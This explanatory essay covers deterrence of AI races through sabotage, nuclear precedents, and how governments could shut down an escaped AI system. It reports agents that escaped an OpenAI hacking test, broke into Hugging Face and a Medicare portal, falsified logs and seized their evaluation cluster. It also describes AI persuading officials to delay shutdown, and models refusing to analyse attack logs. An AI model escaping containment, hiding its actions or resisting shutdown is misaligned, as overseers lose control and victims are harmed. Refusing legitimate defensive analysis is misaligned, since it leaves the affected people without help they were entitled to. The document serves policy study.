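Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit its AI development, but each could disrupt the other's with spies, hackers or missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this threat could keep the peace without a treaty. If rivals can sabotage every large AI project, no government can expect to complete a bid for dominance, so it has little reason to start one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

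### From espionage to missiles

A state might want to stop a rival's project because it fears that the rival will use a superintelligence to dominate it, or that the rival will lose control of the system.

Rivals would watch above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. A state that saw this coming could take increasingly drastic steps:

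- It spies on the project to learn how far it has got.
- Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training, so that the model turns out badly and its developers may blame themselves.
- Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
- Missiles or aircraft destroy the data centre, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a last resort.
- The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

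The milder steps come first because they are less likely to start a war. An open attack also warns the rival that worse may follow. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states could also attack the chip supply chain, and mutual threats like these may arise if nobody plans anything better.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep their AI projects vulnerable on purpose. Rivals would explain what might provoke each step of escalation, and would build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against fortifying data centres in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

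### How reliable the sabotage has to be

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that a state that gives up an AI project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so it may as well try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 and the attempt costs 10. The state then gains on average by trying unless sabotage has at least a 90 percent chance of stopping the project. If failure also brought a punishment as bad as losing another 100, such as a wider war, a 45 percent chance would be enough to deter it. The threat therefore deters much better if the attacker is willing to damage more than the project, but this willingness is also the main source of danger.

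Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a government that refuses to be deterred, because it slows the project, makes the government spend money on protection and shows how determined it is. They also doubt that any government would continue whatever the consequences. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone from starting a race.

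### Seeing the project and damaging it

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold questions whether rivals would see enough of each other's AI work for deterrence to succeed. Even when satellites find a data centre, they can't show whether its computers are being used to answer customers or to design new models. A government would need spies or stolen records to tell the difference, and a sudden advance could still surprise it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to a mistaken attack, but say any race for superintelligence carries this danger, with or without their proposal.

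The argument that today's AI projects are easy to damage is stronger. A leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the buildings that house them produce too much heat to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

But Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a company can rebuild a data centre, move the work elsewhere or divide it among many sites. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also thinks there are too many targets. Once training is over, the developer can copy the weights to other buildings. Bombing the original site would then reduce the number of copies the developer could run, but it wouldn't destroy the model.

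Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous by taking away a rival state's mildest options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI helps laboratories catch spies and keep out hackers, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack. Yet governments already have a good reason to want that security, because it also keeps model weights away from terrorists and criminals.

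### Where is the red line?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival could tell which step went too far. David Abecassis makes a similar point in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. His seven conditions for deterrence include a red line that a state must cross to get what it wants and that others can monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line. They report Abecassis's objection that such research might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They answer that most projections give months or years, and that governments could choose an earlier line if necessary. They also think a red line can be somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival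 has tested where that line lies.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A national blackout is obvious to everyone, whereas AI can take over research gradually inside a private company. Employees of frontier companies claimed in their July 2026 letter that full automation was close, yet neither government has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's laboratories in response. Perhaps they have made such threats in secret, or don't believe the claim. As Wildeford and Delaney observe, governments still treat training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger.

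### What the victim would do

The hardest condition to meet is that the victim accepts the loss without retaliating. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Suppose a rival state's leaders count domination as a loss of 500 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, and think an attack has an even chance of stopping the American project. If the attack also had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, it would make sense only if they thought the chance of domination without an attack was above 40 percent. Few leaders are likely to be that sure about a technology nobody has built. Mazarr also finds the threat hard to believe.

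Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance is itself aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. Even if they are right, the victim may disagree. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the attacker, because a ruined training run is a setback whoever caused it. But sabotage can't serve as a warning unless the victim knows who did it, and a victim that guesses may retaliate against the wrong country.

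### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. States have attacked several nuclear programmes since 1981, so there is some evidence of how long sabotage and bombing can delay one.

| Attack | What it damaged | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, June 1981 | A French-built reactor that had not yet started | No agreed figure | Began a secret weapons programme and was close to a bomb by 1991 |
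| Stuxnet, Iran, around 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Up to two years according to American officials, much less according to sceptics | Replaced the machines and installed many more |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | From a few months to two years | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |

The Israeli raid on the Osirak reactor closed one route to a bomb, because Iraq never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011, from Iraqi sources, that the raid also triggered a weapons programme that had not existed before. That programme used slower and more difficult methods and was better hidden. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

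Iran recovered from Stuxnet faster than Iraq recovered from the raid. Its stock of enriched uranium kept growing, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and begun enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. The 2015 nuclear deal achieved much more than the malware, since Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. Sabotage may have helped bring Iran to the talks, though economic sanctions probably mattered more. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its programme again. In April 2021, two days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to the level needed for a bomb.

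Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in on 22 June, using some of their heaviest bombs to reach the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. Afterward, inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The delay did not satisfy the United States and Israel for even a year, and they attacked Iran again, on a larger scale, in February 2026.

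Attacks have occasionally had more lasting results. Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. But Syria had relied on North Korean help. The United States and China have their own AI engineers, just as Iran had its own nuclear engineers.

A delay of a year or two might be worth more in AI than it was in Iran, if governments used it to negotiate or researchers used it to make AI safer. But better training methods could let the victim rebuild with fewer chips, which it would have learned to hide better. Iraq, Iran and Syria had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme as a precedent, but North Korea went on to build an arsenal, and no country has bombed it since.

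### How the race could lead to war

States racing to build AGI might go to war because they fear falling behind. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might also fight to secure AGI's advantages for themselves. A country that already has AGI, for example, may attack to remain the only one. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer to start a war at once if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' models.

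In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that the race will lead to war only if leaders come to want an attack and deterrence fails to stop them. Both depend on what leaders believe about AGI. A government convinced that its rival is about to win might attack a project that was years from success, while one that saw AGI as an ordinary commercial product might ignore a real danger. Mueller adds that China may not want to attack at all, because it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and try to put them to better use.

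He describes three ways to discourage an attack on AI projects:

- **Protection** makes an attack less likely to succeed. A country can guard its data centres, spread the work over several sites and prepare to rebuild. It has to pay for this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it has left unprotected. Mueller also includes striking the rival's weapons first, which could easily start the war it was meant to prevent.
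- **Threatened retaliation** makes an attack more costly. Damaging the attacker's own AI projects may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race would gladly sacrifice its laboratories to destroy the leader's. A much harsher threat is less believable after a small attack, and retaliation is impossible if nobody knows who was responsible.
- **Reassurance** makes peace more attractive. The leader can share technology, show what it is doing or leave its own data centres open to attack. Mueller recalls that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought their position was desperate, and a country facing defeat in the AI race might feel the same. Benefits that continue only while both sides behave well are more credible than a single promise.

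These approaches conflict in places, as Mueller acknowledges, since a country can't make its data centres both as safe and as vulnerable as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues choose vulnerability. Frelinger and Mueller choose resilience in their later "AGI Rideout" strategy, in which the United States would make its AI industry able to survive an attack. Mazarr also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint.

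Resilience is probably the safer choice for a country that can't be sure what its rivals believe. It requires no agreement about red lines, and a country confident that it can recover has less reason to retaliate hastily. But it doesn't reduce its rivals' fear. If China could no longer hope to slow an American project, it would want some other assurance about how the United States would use the result.

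Some steps help without interfering with the others. Being able to identify an attacker strengthens deterrence and threatens no one. Governments can also avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for their armies, although Mueller recognises that companies seeking investment have an incentive to exaggerate and get much more attention.

### Would a faster race be safer?

If mistaken beliefs are the danger, ending the uncertainty quickly might be better. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues in the Perry World House volume that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to building it. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

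In her view, AGI could then help keep the peace. Governments and companies could use their own systems, with shared methods, to simulate how a rival might react to a blockade or sanctions. If both sides expected roughly the same consequences, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that speed itself is the danger. Companies once held new models back for months, he writes, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine them. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain some of the acceleration, but he thinks that if they explained all of it, companies would have fixed more known faults before release. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to each other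 faster than people can intervene.

An example with invented numbers shows what the two disagree about. If the uncertain period lasts 20 years and each year carries a 2 percent chance of war, the total chance is about 33 percent. Shortening the period to 5 years reduces it to about 10 percent. But if rushing raises the yearly chance to 8 percent, the total over those 5 years is about 34 percent, so rushing has not reduced the risk.

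Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so she sees a long period of uncertainty that a faster race could shorten. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, a faster race would remove little uncertainty and leave even less time to fix mistakes.

Kreps's argument also assumes that governments can see each other's test results and the size of each other's training runs, but she concedes that a state that reveals these while its rival hides them may lose its advantage. A race encourages secrecy, so it may prolong the uncertainty she wants to end. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 also fits Brundage's warning better, although a slower company might have made the same mistakes. The strongest part of Kreps's case is that rivals need to see each other's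 progress, and governments could act on that without anyone speeding up AI development.

### Force as a treaty's last resort

Some supporters of a treaty also want countries to be willing to enforce it by force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that countries in a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty contains a more limited version of this proposal.

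Under that article, members with credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence could impose trade restrictions, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI's *Summary* says they could launch targeted cyber or military attacks only in an emergency or after trying everything else. The attackers would have to limit harm to others, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work stopped. The treaty's Executive Council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

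Brundage argues that this kind of force differs from an ordinary preventive attack because the force responds to a breach of rules that states have already agreed on. Such rules would fix several of MAIM's weaknesses. Inspectors would see more than spies do, and a limit on training operations is clearer than a warning about superintelligence. A government that had signed Article XII would also know what to expect if it broke the treaty, though it might still fight back.

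A country outside the treaty would not have agreed to any of this. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a treaty can't take that protection away from a country that hasn't joined it. Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, but the Council unanimously condemned the raid.

Enforcement would be weakest against China and the United States, where it would matter most. A coalition might bomb a secret data centre in a small country, but it could hardly bomb one in either of these two without risking nuclear war. Either could also use its veto on the council to block a finding against itself.

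Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold back a race for some years, until states can move to something more stable and easier to verify. They say a minimal version needs no new treaty, but the more stable versions include inspections and enforcement, which rivals would have to negotiate. They also argue, rightly, that no wary government will accept a halt unless it can detect and stop cheating. But a government could respond to cheating without bombing. The United States or China could cut off the other's supply of chips or restart its own project, much as nuclear powers have relied on being able to rebuild their arsenals if a rival broke a treaty. Either response would work only if the country discovered the breach early enough to catch up.

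## What could governments do about an AI system already out of control?

Sanctions, sabotage and threats of retaliation work by changing what a government decides, so they are no use against an AI system that no government controls. Somebody has to find the system and switch it off. The first real evidence of how quickly people notice an escaped AI agent comes from two incidents in 2026, and in both they took a long time.

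### How long people took to notice

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. Agents running on two of those models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. VOA cites a count of nearly 700 agents, which falsified logs to hide their activity. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the earliest action that investigators recovered to 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July.

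Hugging Face contained the attack in about two days, but nobody knew for another week whose agents had carried it out. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, unaware that its own agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered an attack on its own systems on 19 July and began cancelling the stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some more, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two attacks were the same incident.

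OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that several warning signs had appeared weeks before. Outsiders cannot easily judge why the company reacted so slowly, because it asked the research groups METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore left out both the earlier warnings and the week of confusion afterwards.

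The second incident went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. The Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out.

Delays like these would matter far more if a system were copying itself. In an example with invented growth rates, one escaped copy multiplies steadily until somebody acts.

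| Delay | Copies if they double every day | Every three days | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (Hugging Face cuts off the agents) | 4 | Fewer than 2 | Fewer than 2 |
| 9 days (OpenAI recognises its own agents) | 512 | 8 | 2 or 3 |
| 84 days (Australia hears of the Medicare break-in) | More than the world's AI chips could run | More than the world's AI chips could run | 4,096 |

Nobody has reported that either incident involved this kind of spread, or that an agent took a copy of its model's weights. If the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI could stop the agents as soon as it knew about them. A loss of control would last only if a system had its own copy of the weights and kept finding new computers faster than people could clear the old ones.

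### Six responses, from mild to desperate

| Response | What it needs | What it would damage | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stops the model | A developer that knows its model is responsible | Services that rely on the model | A copy is running somewhere else |
| Cloud companies and data centres cut it off | The right accounts or buildings, and legal power over them | Other customers on the same machines | Copies are running in countries that won't help |
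| Operators isolate their networks | A list of vital systems and a way to run them by hand | Whatever depends on the connection | The system is already inside |
| Other AI programs hunt it down | Tools that nobody has built | Computers the tools invade | The escaped system adapts faster than the tools |
| Governments shut down the internet | Control of network companies in many countries | Payments, hospitals, emergency services | The system has found other routes |
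| Nuclear explosions in space destroy electronics | Dozens or hundreds of warheads | Power grids, and perhaps peace between nuclear powers | The system has shielded machines or backups |

Stopping the model at its developer is by far the least disruptive response, but it is never available for open-weight models. The developer has to stop training runs and internal tests as well as the service it sells. The July attack came from an internal test, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage, so it could stop that model without inconveniencing any customers. It would be harder to switch off a model that thousands of hospitals and companies used every day, and managers might wait for more proof. Keeping an older model ready as a replacement would make the decision easier.

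If a copy has escaped, the next step is to cut off the computers it uses. A leading model is harder to hide than ordinary malware because each running copy needs several specialised chips. If each copy needs eight, a thousand copies would need 8,000 chips, only about 0.04 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but these chips are in buildings that have owners and electricity bills. In an emergency, investigators could therefore also use the register of chips that a superintelligence treaty would require to find out which owners to call. The register would help much less against a smaller model that could run on an ordinary computer.

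Isolating networks protects possible victims without anyone having to find the system first. But an organisation that disconnects also loses its online tools, which may include the AI it needs to understand the attack. Hugging Face had trouble getting AI help even while connected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hospitals and power companies would be wise to keep a capable model on their own machines, or to arrange access with a developer before they need it.

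### RAND's last resorts

The last three rows of the table come from *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study of measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes a system far more dangerous than any known today, one that has spread around the world, can act on physical machinery, needs no human maintainers and threatens both the US government and people in general.

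Vermeer considers two kinds of program that could fight an escaped AI system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the system's copies and delete them. The hunter might need as much independence as its target to keep up with it, in which case people could lose control of the hunter too. Vermeer thinks the defenders would have one advantage, because governments could give the hunter whole data centres while the escaped system has to steal its computing power. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

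Shutting down the internet is difficult because its designers built it to survive failures. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and a capable system might find routes through smaller networks.
- The operators of the internet's central address directory could switch it off. Nine of the 12 are American. But saved copies of the directory would keep most of the internet usable for about a day, and software can manage without it by using numerical addresses.
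- Engineers could disconnect the sites where networks meet. There are more than 1,500, besides some 600 active or planned undersea cables, so this would take thousands of people at hundreds of places. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 sites and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but much of it could find another way.

Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the system. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work offline.

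The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, sending out electromagnetic pulses that can burn out electronics below. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding weakens them about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. The attack might therefore ruin the power grid that people need while leaving many of the AI's computers intact. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer gives convincing reasons to doubt that the conditions for using this option could ever be met.

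A government could not rely on any of the three. Vermeer sensibly concludes that countries should work together beforehand to prepare many local shutdowns, so that nobody has to attempt a global one alone.

### What officials chose in an exercise

RAND has also rehearsed such a crisis in a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", part of the "Day After AGI" series. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which players acted as the president's most senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

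In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, a week later, the players learn that AI agents with no known motive carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI that nobody controlled, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can't mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so blaming the wrong party would do serious harm. Fear of further attacks also pushed the players towards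 more aggressive measures.

The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached. But in every run they questioned whether the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. It doesn't know where they all are, and private companies, some of them foreign, make and run them. The players also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI. Most of those experts work for AI companies. In one run the players pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that any response would depend on. All four groups wanted a private line to Beijing set up in advance.

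Four short games can't predict what a real president would do, and RAND wrote the scenario to explore a loss of control. But the attribution problem has since arisen in a real incident. Attribution took a week in the game. In July 2026 it took nine days from the break-in, even though the agents belonged to a well-known American company that was already investigating. If they had attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent those nine days assuming that Washington had ordered the attack.

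### Is shutting a system down harder than it sounds?

Paul Christiano helped invent the main method of training chatbots on human feedback, and was head of safety at the US government's AI testing agency until 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in a personal capacity, which he and Wiblin have published with an introduction. He sees a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, meaning people could no longer stop them. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance at roughly even. He says no model or past record supports any such estimate.

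In the second lecture he argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He expects AI systems to have advantages over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, controlling drones and robots, and developing new weapons. Each advantage could defeat a different part of a government's response. Skilled hacking would give a system more computers to run on. Persuasion may matter even more, because a person has to order any shutdown, and a system that convinced some officials or managers that the alarm was false might gain weeks. Controlling robots would make the system less dependent on human technicians.

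There are good reasons to think an escaped system might do terrible harm for a month and still lose. AI systems run on chips that people make, power and repair, and no system today could keep a data centre going without people. A stolen copy would have only the computers it could find, while its opponents would have the rest of the world's. Vermeer sees this as the advantage of a hunter program. When agents attacked a real company in July, the company stopped them within days.

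The objection about computers is weaker if the trouble starts inside a large AI company, because the system could begin with some of the best computers. In July the agents took over the cluster that was running their own evaluation, and Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. An AI system's dependence on human labour looks like the strongest protection for now, but it will shrink as robots improve. Christiano would slow AI development now, so that people and procedures are ready to carry out a shutdown by the time one is needed.

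### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is close to what RAND's players asked for. Its usefulness depends on what would trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but it seems better because an escaped system is easiest to stop before it has done much damage.

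Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident that involves nuclear command systems. For ordinary cases, Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

Neither government appears to have announced a threshold, named the staff or explained how it would protect sensitive information from the other side. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend largely on that protection. A useful warning has to describe how the escaped system gets into computers, and that description could also help the other side's hackers.

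As Triolo says, each government would also have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it. Washington can't warn Beijing about something an American company hasn't told it. A duty to report within a day would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI went public one day after it understood what had happened. In the Medicare case, it would have sped up reporting by 10 to 40 days, but OpenAI took six weeks or more to notice the incident, and only better monitoring by developers could shorten that delay.

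### The shutdown promise in the Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a voluntary declaration on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to set up reliable ways of stopping any model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is valuable because it includes tests like the one that got loose in July. The words "within their control" exclude stolen copies and open-weight models in other people's hands.

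The declaration also promises early warnings, shared information about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), the declaration builds on a September statement in which 22 countries, prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack, called for joint reporting of such incidents.

Six countries signed the Paris Call at first, and the Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although Bessent took part in the discussions. The signatories set no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complains that the declaration lacks enforcement power.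 BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce it. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the urgent priorities, but the version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves it out.

A shutdown promise would be easier to verify than a limit on research. Inspectors could arrive unannounced, ask a developer to stop a particular model everywhere it runs, and time how long that takes. They would need to see very little of the model itself. They could also give the developer a log of an attack and ask whether its own agents were responsible, which was the harder part of the July incident. The declaration, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already signed, requires no such drills and sets no time limit, but its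 signatories could add both without waiting for the US or Chinese government.
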